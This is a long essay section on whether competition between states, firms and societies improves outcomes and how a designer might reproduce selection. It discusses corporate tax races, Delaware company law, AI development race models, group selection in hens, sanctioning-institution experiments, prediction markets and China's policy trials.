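Fish farmers in one country can ask their government to make filters compulsory, but competing governments have nobody above them to ask. In *The New Systems Competition*, the economist Hans-Werner Sinn (2004) argues that this problem is common because states take on the tasks that private markets fail to carry out, which he calls the selection principle. If states then compete for mobile people and capital as firms compete for customers, the original market failure is likely to return.

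The welfare state is one of his examples. Parents who don't know how their children will fare in life might agree that the lucky should support the unlucky. Private insurers cannot sell this protection, because people can sign contracts only as adults, and by then those who are likely to succeed have little reason to join. A state can make everyone contribute, unless the successful can leave. If they can, each government gains by treating its net contributors a little better than its neighbours do, and its welfare recipients a little worse. When all governments do this, hardly anyone moves and no government gains, but people everywhere have less protection.

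Bank regulation fails in a similar way. Suppose lax rules let a country's banks gain 6 while their creditors lose 10, a net loss of 4. If half the creditors live abroad and cannot judge how safe the banks are, the country gains 6 and loses only 5. Every government is tempted to relax its rules in this way, and the result is what Sinn calls "a competition of laxity".

Sinn accepts that competition forces badly run governments to copy more successful ones, but he objects that they will copy whatever attracts mobile people and capital, which may be bad for the world as a whole. He thinks better of the older rivalry between states, which took place behind largely closed borders and worked through observation, imitation and innovation. His argument is therefore also a problem for designed diversity with a right of exit. In Nozick's framework, for example, a generous community could lose the members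 who fund its generosity.

### Has corporate tax raced to the bottom?

Corporate tax is a good test, because companies can move profits and investment more easily than most people can move house. The Tax Foundation (2025), an American research group, puts the world's average rate at 40.18% in 1980 and 23.58% in 2025. For a different set of countries, the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2025* (2025) shows a fall from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019. The average then stayed at around 21.2% from 2020 to 2026, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026).

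Corporate tax revenue did not fall with headline rates. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that corporate tax rose from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023. In low-income countries it grew from 0.8% of GDP to 3.1%, close to the 3.6% of high-income countries, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026). Many governments removed deductions when they cut rates, and company profits also grew. Sinn's forecast that the European welfare state would probably be dismantled has not come true so far, though he expected the process to take decades. Public social spending in most rich countries takes at least as large a share of output as it did in 2000, partly because their populations are older.

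The pressure persists. *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that if a country raises its corporate tax rate by one percentage point relative to other countries, foreign investment falls by a total of about 0.5% of GDP over three years.

Governments have responded by agreeing on a minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that large multinational groups should pay at least 15%. By mid-2026 about 65 had introduced the tax or taken active steps towards it, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reports an OECD estimate that the minimum tax raised an extra €79–109 billion in 2024, its first year, without a clear loss of jobs or investment. Average rates had already levelled off before the agreement, so the minimum tax cannot explain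 the whole change.

The agreement shows that independent states can limit a race without a world government. It also shows how much such limits depend on the strongest states. In June 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from important parts of the scheme, after Congress considered retaliatory taxes.

### The dispute over Delaware

Scholars have long argued about whether competition between states makes American company law better or worse. A company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and the law of the state it chooses then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. About two-thirds of the largest American companies have chosen Delaware, whose budget relies heavily on their fees.

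William Cary, a law professor and former head of the federal securities regulator, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Breton's *Competitive Federalism and Incipient Globalization* (2003) credits him with the first systematic discussion of the race to the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers could exploit them. The lower share price would raise the company's cost of capital, and someone might buy the company and dismiss the managers. On this view, states are in a race to the top because they compete to offer the law that investors value most.

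The evidence is divided. Robert Daines found in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) that investors valued Delaware companies more highly than comparable ones incorporated elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian found in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) that the advantage existed only among small companies and disappeared after 1996. States still compete for incorporations. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, and in March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder. Supporters said the change made the law more predictable, and opponents thought Delaware was giving in to powerful owners.

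Winter's argument holds only to the extent that investors can see the effects of a law and charge for them. This mechanism does not protect people outside the bargain, such as residents of a town that a company pollutes. Delaware also competes under a sovereign, since Congress could replace state company law with federal law. The case gives some support to designed diversity, because a state that loses companies loses revenue even though Congress can override its laws.

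### Racing to build AI

Some races endanger everyone, including the winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

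Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* increases its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, but this costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which among *n* equal teams has probability 1/*n*. The gain *εse*/*μ* and the loss *ε*/*n* are equal when

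*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or when *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes the disaster, so each has less reason to be careful. The table gives the risk of disaster, 1 − *s*, when *μ* is 1.

| Number of teams | Risk at full enmity (*e* = 1) | Risk at half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

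Nobody in this model misjudges the danger, whereas the unilateralist's curse requires at least one mistaken optimist.

Close races are also more dangerous. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.1.

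Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 10 and full enmity, the risk is about 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that information about capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result: rivals may compete more if they learn that they are close, but less if they learn that they are far apart.

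The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model in which firms can make promises. In the model, firms may all prefer a slower race but be unable to slow down alone. They may even keep racing when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because otherwise a rival will build it. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

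AI developers faced this problem openly in 2026. In February Anthropic, the maker of Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry-wide coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers should pace their work, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. These events fit the models, in which caution depends on a firm's lead and is hard to sustain alone, though public statements cannot establish the firms' motives.

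### Can competition favour cooperation?

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questions Alexander's claim that intense competition destroys everything except the drive to compete. He points out that many species of plankton coexist even though they compete fiercely for light and nutrients in a fairly uniform ocean. An organism that puts energy into one ability has less for another, which leaves room for specialists. Also, when a species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to a coalition forming against a state that is growing too powerful.

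He thinks human values came from competition too. A group whose members cooperate is much stronger than the same people acting alone, so competition favoured affection, loyalty, and the anger that leads people to punish cheats. Like Hanson, he believes a lack of competitive pressure mostly produces drift, and that most random departures from a well-adapted way of life are for the worse.

Natural selection has produced many parasites as well as varied plankton, so the variety of plankton does not show that competition produces good societies. Competition between groups can favour kindness towards members together with violence towards outsiders, as the New Guinea clans show. People also judge the results by values that, on Millidge's own account, came from competition, so their approval is weak evidence that the process tends towards the good. His better example is liberalism, which lets people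 with different beliefs work together and whose societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But some of those societies were also conquering empires with superior weapons, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from liberalism.

Millidge himself says that cooperation evolves only when the parties have roughly equal power, can gain something from one another, meet repeatedly, and remember how others behaved. He doubts that advanced AI systems would always satisfy these conditions, because one might far outstrip the rest, or several might merge. He suspects that competition among them could end in a permanent singleton.

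In an essay on the same subject, Millidge argues that a world of many AI systems with similar power would reduce the need to race. A developer a few months behind would lose some sales but survive, and people could learn from one failed system before building the next. He and Armstrong and colleagues reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about what the winner gets. Rivals who can come second and recover have less reason to take desperate risks, but the 2013 model has only one winner, as does Hoffman's tournament. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that making a small lead more decisive usually leaves a race at least as dangerous.

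### Rivalry without war

Critics of designed diversity can use this point to defend a rivalry in which badly run societies lose people, investment and prestige, while shared rules prevent anyone from taking everything by force. Breton describes a partial example. In the 1930s governments fought tariff wars and repeatedly devalued their currencies to undercut one another. After 1945 they set up common bodies to restrain both practices, and by 2003, when he was writing, no serious tariff war had followed. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs by large amounts, which showed that a powerful member can disregard such rules.

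Breton also describes a form of competition that doesn't require anyone to move. The economist Pierre Salmon suggested that voters compare their own government with governments elsewhere and remove it if it does worse. Timothy Besley and Anne Case found in *Incumbent Behavior* (1995) that American voters judged their governors' tax increases against those in neighbouring states. This kind of competition avoids Sinn's problem because it doesn't depend on mobile taxpayers. It also puts leaders' own positions at risk, whereas Hoffman's kings could lose a war and keep their thrones. But it works only where voters can dismiss their rulers, and voters may reward policies that harm foreigners.

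A state can disappear through peaceful rivalry. East Germany lost about three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Those who stayed could compare their lives with what they saw on West German television. After mass protests opened the border in 1989, they elected a government that favoured rapid unification, and in October 1990 their state joined West Germany. East Germany's political institutions vanished almost at once, and West German taxpayers helped to support its people.

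This was elimination without conquest, with stakes as high as the critics could ask for. But it came at the end of a Cold War that had brought the world close to nuclear war in 1962. It also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to keep the more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany in their barracks in 1989. The Soviet Union had sent troops to keep communist governments in power in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and no higher authority could have stopped Gorbachev from doing the same.

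## Can a designer reproduce selection without letting societies die?

In a 2026 comment on MacAskill's essay about viatopia, the philosopher Simon Goldstein sketched a designed substitute for rivalry. He suggested keeping several types of civilisation going, adding a source of new variants, and arranging selection so that fitness correlates with welfare. He wrote that if this worked, people could expect welfare to rise in the long run.

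Fitness here means how fast a society grows or wins imitators. A designer could influence it by deciding which societies receive new land, money or settlers. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 shows how much this would help. Let *z* be a society's welfare and *w* its fitness, scaled so that average fitness is 1. Over one generation,

change in average welfare = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × Δ*z*)

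The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if fitter societies tend to have higher welfare. Δ*z* is the change in welfare within a society over the generation.

Suppose three societies of equal size have welfare scores of 4, 6 and 8, and the designer gives them fitnesses of 0.8, 1 and 1.2. The covariance between fitness and welfare is about 0.27, so average welfare rises from 6 to 6.27. No society has to die. If the total population grows by 25% in the same generation, the lowest-scoring society keeps its present size while the other two grow.

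But if welfare inside every society also falls by 0.3, the average ends up slightly below 6. Goldstein's proposal works through the covariance, while Hanson's claim about cultural drift concerns decay inside societies. Mutation affects both. It creates the differences that selection acts on, but most random changes to a working society probably make it worse. The designer therefore needs selection strong enough to raise average welfare faster than decay lowers it, which requires large rewards and penalties.

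### Paying districts by their neighbours' costs

A designer has to know what good performance is in order to reward it. Hayek raised this difficulty against Lange's planners. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) offered a way round it for regulated monopolies, which have little incentive to reduce costs. The regulator bases each firm's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

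The same idea can apply to districts that provide the same public services. Suppose a central government pays each of three districts the average of the other two districts' costs.

| District | Own cost | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 95 | +15 |

A district's own cost has no effect on the payment it receives, so the district keeps everything it saves. If A cuts its cost to 90, its loss shrinks from 15 to 5. The cut also lowers B's payment to 85, so B now loses 5 and has a reason to cut costs too. The government does not need to know the lowest possible cost, and its payments always add up to what the three districts spend.

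The scheme also gives districts a reason to stop cutting costs at the right point. Suppose the first saving of 10 takes A's managers effort worth 4, the second takes effort worth 7, and the third takes effort worth 12. Managers who keep the savings will make the first two cuts and refuse the third, as a fully informed planner would want. If the government reimbursed A's costs, they would make no cuts. Shleifer shows that, in equilibrium, each firm chooses the socially efficient amount of cost reduction.

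This works only if the districts are comparable. District A may have high costs because it is mountainous. Shleifer's scheme can adjust only for differences that the regulator can observe. If mountains typically add 15 to costs, for example, the government can pay A 100 instead of 85. This is a problem for designed diversity, because the more the licensed societies differ, the less the government can learn about one society's costs from another's. A trading city and a religious farming community may not be trying to produce the same things.

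The districts must also not collude. If all three agree to let their costs stay at 100, each receives 100 and nobody has to make an effort. Any district could break the agreement by cutting its cost to 80 and keeping the other 20, but three governors who meet every year may trust one another not to.

Finally, the government must be willing to let A lose 15, or the soft budget constraint returns. The government could still dismiss A's managers and keep services running for the residents.

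### Selecting hens by the cage

Yardstick competition gives managers a stake in doing well, but it does not make good variants multiply. Animal breeders can make them multiply, and their experience with hens shows that the results depend heavily on what they compare.

Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hen in a cage of nine lays 10 more eggs a year by pecking the others, but each of her eight cage-mates lays 5 fewer as a result. A breeder who picks the best layers will pick the hens that peck. Once all nine peck, each lays 30 fewer eggs a year than if none did, because she gains 10 from her own pecking and loses 40 from being pecked.

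Starting in 1982, Muir instead housed hens with the same father together and accepted or rejected each family as a group (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). The cages held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Longer survival accounts for most of the extra eggs, but the hens also laid more often while alive.

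Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. At the rates clans died out in New Guinea, a useful trait would typically have needed dozens of generations to spread. A breeder who decides which groups reproduce can spread a trait much faster than haphazard extinction does.

Muir compared his hens with an unselected line that he kept one to a cage, and 9.1% of that line died in the sixth generation. His hens had become about as likely to survive in groups as unselected hens were alone. He did not compare them with a line bred from the best individuals, but other work suggests that such a line would have done worse. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes experiments on the population size of flour beetles and the leaf area of a small plant, *Arabidopsis*. In both, selecting groups worked but selecting individuals did not. *Genetic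 parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* warns that selecting individual hens for low mortality can also backfire, because it ignores each hen's effect on her cage-mates.

These results support the idea that a designer can choose a measure and improve a population by that measure. They are also a reason not to rank societies only by their own output, since a society that took most of a river's water might look productive while it ruined the society downstream.

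But Muir could stop every hen in a failed group from breeding, and no decent sovereign could do that to people. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* explains that group selection works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives and rarely exchange migrants, and when entire groups become extinct. A sovereign's selection would be weaker, because people from a failed society would carry their habits elsewhere.

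### Moving between two sets of rules

People, unlike hens, can choose their own group. *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, reports an experiment on how they choose. The 84 participants played in seven groups of twelve for 30 rounds. At the start of every round, each participant chose one of two communities to join.

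In both communities, members received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among that community's members, including those who had given nothing. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of only one community could spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. Participants could see the average earnings in both communities before choosing a community again.

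Leaving the second 20 tokens aside, suppose a community has ten members. If they all contribute 20, each gets back 32. If one keeps his 20 while the others contribute, he has 48.8 and they have 28.8 each. But if each of the nine spends one token to punish him, he loses 27 and is left with 21.8, so he would have done better to contribute.

| | Without sanctions | With sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants, first round | 63% | 37% |
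| Share of participants, last round | 7% | 93% |
| Average contribution, last round | 3.2 | 19.3 |
| Average earnings, first round | 44.3 | 39.2 |
| Average earnings, last round | 41.9 | 51.4 |

Gürerk and his colleagues write in their paper's summary, quoted by Giberson (2006), that the sanction-free society "becomes fully depopulated". That slightly overstates the result, since a few participants remained at the end, but one set of rules had clearly displaced the other without harming anyone who left.

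Before the fifth round, members of the community with sanctions earned 36.7 tokens on average, compared with 42.6 in the other community. After the fifth round they earned 47.1, compared with 41.4. A designer who closed the lower-earning community after four rounds would have closed the one that went on to earn more. It survived because enough people joined it while its members were still earning less.

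In 2023 Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The results met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and earnings were not significantly higher with sanctions in Oxford or Warsaw. More than half the participants in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round, so the initial reluctance in the original experiment may not be typical. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution against applying the result to other cultures and note that sanctions might fail if punishing people cost more.

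Sinn worries that generous communities will lose the people who fund them. In this experiment the contributors stayed, because they could make freeloading unprofitable. But everyone started each round with the same number of tokens, so nobody was permanently poor. A welfare state also supports people who cannot contribute, and punishing them would defeat its purpose.

Moving was also free and immediate, and participants knew exactly how much people in the other community earned. The experimenters wrote both sets of rules, so participants chose between institutions but did not invent any.

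### Forecasting with nothing to lose

Mises doubted that officials would invest carefully without risking their own wealth. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) tested a related idea with American football. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. If a contract pays 100 when a team wins and nothing when it loses, a price of 65 suggests that traders think the team has a 65% chance of winning.

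Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared the prices for 208 games on two websites during the 2003 season. TradeSports used real money and NewsFutures used play money. On average, the TradeSports price implied a 43.9% chance of winning for the eventual loser, and the NewsFutures price implied 43.6%. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After fourteen weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th and the real-money market ranked 12th.

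NewsFutures even gave more play money to traders who ran low, which looks like a small-scale soft budget constraint. But a rescued trader got back only a small sum, while some skilled traders had built up as much as 20,000 times the starting allowance. Poor forecasters could keep playing, but they had little money to move prices. Traders also had something to gain from success, because the richest could bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

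This is good evidence for Goldstein's kind of selection, because the market improved by reducing the influence of losers without expelling them. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but people can have it for reasons unrelated to forecasting, while on a play-money site they can become rich only by forecasting well.

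The evidence comes from football, an unusually easy subject. Newspapers and bettors had already studied the teams closely, and traders had little reason to misstate their views. But a governor who has to predict his own society's success has an obvious reason to exaggerate it. Servan-Schreiber was also the chief executive of NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result.

Also, the traders only made forecasts, while Mises's investors decided which factories to build. That difference matters for futarchy, Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets choose policies.

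### Why neighbours experiment badly

Selection also needs societies willing to try something new. In 1932 Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, praised the American system because a state could "serve as a laboratory" without endangering the rest of the country. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, call this picture a mythology. States are wary of risk, and they can avoid the cost of an experiment by waiting for another state to run it.

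Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, argue that states also have reason to choose the wrong experiments. In their model, two districts want somewhat different policies. Each chooses a policy and decides whether to spend resources trying to make it work. Afterwards, each can keep its own policy or copy the other's.

In their numerical example, an attempt costs 1/4 and succeeds with probability 1/3, and a success is worth 1. A district on its own would make the attempt, because the expected gain of 1/3 is more than 1/4. But suppose its neighbour is already trying a policy that would suit it equally well. The district's attempt now helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which has a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. That is less than 1/4, so the district waits.

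Each district wants its neighbour to make its own attempt, because it might then be able to copy the result. It can encourage this by choosing a policy that the neighbour would dislike copying. Each district therefore moves its policy away from the other's, and even away from the one it prefers. Both would do better if their policies were closer together, because each could then make more use of the other's success.

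Callander and Harstad then add a central government that lets the districts experiment and later imposes one policy on both. If only one policy has worked, the government chooses that one. Otherwise it chooses the policy closer to what the median voter wants. A district that doesn't experiment may have to adopt its neighbour's policy even if that policy has failed. This gives both districts a stronger reason to experiment, and neither has to make its policy as unattractive to the other as it did without the central government.

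The table applies their equations to the same example and assumes that the districts' preferred policies are 0.3 apart. A district's loss from a policy is the square of the distance between that policy and the one it prefers.

| Arrangement | Distance between the policies tried | Average gain per district |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two together | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Independent districts | 0.83 | 0.18 |
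| Centre later imposes one policy | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament. The loser survives but has to live under the winner's policy, so losing has a consequence but destroys no one. The tournament also spreads successful policies, whereas critics expect a sovereign to veto them. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) cites American health reform, in which the federal government eventually adopted elements of a Massachusetts scheme.

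The tournament helps only in a narrow range of cases. In this example it does worse than independence if the preferred policies are more than about 0.35 apart, because the loss from uniformity is then too large. With *n* districts, it can help only if *n* is less than 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. It therefore never helps if attempts succeed at least half the time, and at a one-in-three chance it can help only with two districts. With a hundred licensed societies, each attempt would need to have less than a 1% chance of success.

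The tournament also uses up the diversity it depends on. Once the centre imposes a single policy, few people try anything else. Callander and Harstad conjecture that a central government will return an issue to the states when it needs new ideas, as they think happened with American welfare policy in the 1990s.

They find that a better solution is for a district to pay a fee when it copies another's policy. If the fee is right, independent districts choose the experiments that are best for both of them, which a centre that imposes uniformity can never achieve. Somebody would have to enforce the fee, but that is a much smaller job than choosing everyone's policies.

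Other assumptions favour independence more. In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, local governments may choose different experiments because each learns more from a new one than from repeating a neighbour's. Callander and Harstad's districts could equally be independent countries, so their argument also counts against rivalry between states. But their districts cannot conquer one another, so waiting for someone else to experiment is safer for them than it might be for a state with dangerous neighbours.

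### Choosing the fitness measure

All these schemes need a measure of success. Muir counted eggs and surviving hens, and the football markets used the final score. For whole societies, the designer must choose the measure, and critics doubt that anyone could choose it well enough.

Price's equation also shows how selection affects a trait the designer doesn't measure. Suppose the three societies' scores of 4, 6 and 8 measure only income, and their scores for trust between neighbours, which nobody records, are 8, 6 and 4. If the designer gives the societies the same fitnesses as before, average income rises from 6 to 6.27 and average trust falls from 6 to 5.73. The designer sees progress, although the sum of the two averages has not changed. If trust had been unrelated to income, selection would not have changed it, but it could still have drifted.

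Unlike hens, people can also change their behaviour to suit the measure. In the yardstick example, district C may have costs of only 80 because it has stopped repairing its bridges. Its low costs reduce the payments to A and B, so a scheme meant to reproduce useful competition gives them a reason to neglect their bridges too.

The designer could start inspecting bridges and add other measures as problems came to light. But someone has to notice each problem first, and some take generations to appear. The experiment with sanctions shows that early results can mislead even when the designer measures the right thing.

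Weaker rewards would reduce the temptation to game the measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong rewards for the measurable parts of a job can draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage may work better. Goldstein's designer cannot easily weaken the rewards, because if cultures tend to decay, selection has to be strong enough to offset the decay. But stronger selection also increases the harm done by a bad measure.

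Goldstein himself preferred to rely mainly on markets, with governments preventing monopoly and taxing activities that harm others. The designer would then not have to score societies directly. Another commenter objected that an efficient market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. A world in which one person has nearly everything and eight billion are miserable can meet that condition. Goldstein agreed that the plan would need redistribution, so someone would still have to decide how much.

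Real rivalry also has a fitness measure, although nobody chose it. Early farming spread despite making people less healthy. Defenders of designed diversity can fairly say that a designer would hardly choose a measure that ignored health so completely, and could revise one that turned out badly. But if the measure can be revised, a society that scores poorly may find it easier to lobby for a new one than to improve. The managers Kornai described similarly learned to spend time with officials rather than improve their firms.

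### Letting residents judge

The designer can avoid choosing a measure by letting people move. Residents notice broken bridges and distrustful neighbours whether or not anyone records them, and each person can decide how much these things matter. Nozick's framework works this way, and the experiment with sanctions suggests that selection through movement can be quick. This selection also handled a slow start better than a designer with an early deadline would have.

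Migration may also encourage more useful experiments. The economist Charles Tiebout proposed in 1956 that people sort themselves among local governments according to the services and taxes they prefer. Such sorting would make districts more different. Callander and Harstad find that some difference is useful because it makes waiting to copy a neighbour less attractive. In their example, independent districts do best when their preferred policies are 0.5 apart, with an average gain of 0.25. At a distance of 0.3, independent districts gained only 0.18 and the central government achieved 0.21. Callander and Harstad leave open whether sorting would produce the right amount of difference.

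Hanson expects migration to make cultures more alike, but it can also make them more distinct. People who move to find like-minded neighbours make societies more distinct, whereas people who move for work or safety may bring different customs with them. In the laboratory, newcomers to the community with sanctions had to fit in quickly, because other members could punish them in the same round. Customs about family life are harder to enforce on newcomers, and a free society may not want to enforce them.

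Residents also judge only what they can see and care about. They overlook harm to outsiders and slow population decline, and they may be content to leave large debts to people not yet born. Young children usually have to live where their parents choose.

Even in a system based on migration, the designer must decide what a society gains when someone moves in. If each newcomer brings only the taxes he will pay, Sinn's race to attract the rich returns. The sovereign could instead attach a grant to each person, with larger grants for people who need more help. Societies would then have a reason to welcome people who need help, but the sovereign would have to decide how much each kind of person was worth.

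## What happened when governments made their own experiments compete?

China's central government has tested hundreds of policies in selected localities and promoted officials whose trials went well. The state of Louisiana closed weak schools in New Orleans or gave them to new operators. England has twice made its public hospitals compete, under different rules each time. In every case one authority licensed the variants and could have ended them, but the people who ran them had something to lose.

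### Household farming in China

China's rulers made officials compete long before they ran orderly policy trials. During the Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong launched in 1958, local leaders tried to outdo one another in reporting record harvests, and the state took grain from villages based on those reports. Tens of millions of people starved. James Kung and Shuo Chen found in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) that the state took more grain from provinces led by alternate members of the Communist Party's Central Committee than from provinces led by full members. Alternates had more to gain because they could still hope for full membership, while full members had little chance of rising further.

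Anhui was one of the worst-hit provinces. In 1961 its leader, Zeng Xisheng, responded by letting households farm their own plots and keep part of what they grew above a target. Most villages in the province soon took up the scheme. Mao had agreed to a small trial but came to see the scheme as a return to private farming. In 1962 the party dismissed Zeng and ordered the villages back to collective work.

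In 1978, two years after Mao's death, eighteen households in the Anhui village of Xiaogang secretly divided their land and promised to raise the children of any village leader jailed for it. National policy still forbade household farming, but the province's new leader, Wan Li, protected villages that tried it, and Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful politician, gave his support in 1980. By the end of 1983 nearly all rural households farmed this way. In *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), Justin Yifu Lin attributed almost half the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to the change.

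The same party vetoed a successful variant and later spread it across the country, so the critics' prediction fits Mao but not Deng. If Anhui had been an independent state, Mao could have stopped its reform only by force, and its neighbours could have watched the results for sixteen years.

### Careers as stakes

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls China's method of reform "experimentation under hierarchy". Localities try things out, while higher officials set the aims and decide which results to spread. *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (Heilmann 2009) describes how senior leaders protect or stop local innovators depending on how useful the results look to them. Heilmann quotes a peasant who said of rural health care that "the base simply falls apart" without a push from the top.

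Officials' own interests therefore strongly influence which reforms succeed. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, Heilmann concludes that experiments worked well in sectors where political elites could benefit from new private and foreign business. The experiments largely failed to provide social goods, which would have required public pressure and strict enforcement by the central government.

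Many economists think that promotion gave local leaders their main reason to seek growth. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. A leader whose province grew one standard deviation faster than average was about a third more likely than average to be promoted. On this account, the party ran a contest much like yardstick competition, except that results affected leaders' careers instead of their payments.

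Later studies disagree about how far up the hierarchy the contest reached. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, found no evidence that growth earned anyone a higher rank in the party's central elite. Ties to top leaders, education and provincial revenue mattered instead. *Political Selection in China* (2015), by Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim, found that growth helped provincial leaders mainly if they already had connections at the top. *Does Performance Matter?* (2018), by Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan, found that performance mattered more at lower levels of government. So county officials probably did compete on performance, but patrons seem to have mattered more near the top.

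Officials could also improve their reported figures without improving actual performance. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had falsified their fiscal data for several years.

### What 633 policy trials showed

In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) compiled the fullest record of China's policy trials. They used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. A ministry typically issued guidelines and chose or invited test sites, whose local governments then published their own plans. If the trial went well, the ministry extended it in further waves and might eventually make it national policy.

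About 54% of the policies went national. Ministries rarely cancelled a failed trial and usually just stopped extending it. Local politicians who took part in a successful trial were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, while those in a failed one had no such advantage. An official could therefore gain a lot by making a trial look good, regardless of how well the policy worked.

The choice of test sites was the first source of distortion. China's planning commission wanted sites fairly representative of the country, but in 80.7% of experiments the sites were richer on average than the places left out. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politicians' interests. Ambitious city leaders took part in more trials. When a new minister took office, the province where he had once worked received 28.8% more of his ministry's experiments.

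In an invented example, a policy raises average income by 3 in rich counties and lowers it by 1 in poor ones, and a quarter of all counties are rich. If 80% of the test sites are rich, the average gain in the trial is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. Across the whole country, it is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.

Something similar happened when China let provinces deal directly with counties over money, bypassing the cities. The trial began mainly in richer counties and eventually covered 1,246. Richer counties gained from the change, while poorer ones grew more slowly. Wang and Yang project that a national version would have had almost no effect on average. The government ended the trial in 2015 instead of extending it to the whole country. It avoided the mistake of a national rollout, but the trial had already harmed many poor counties.

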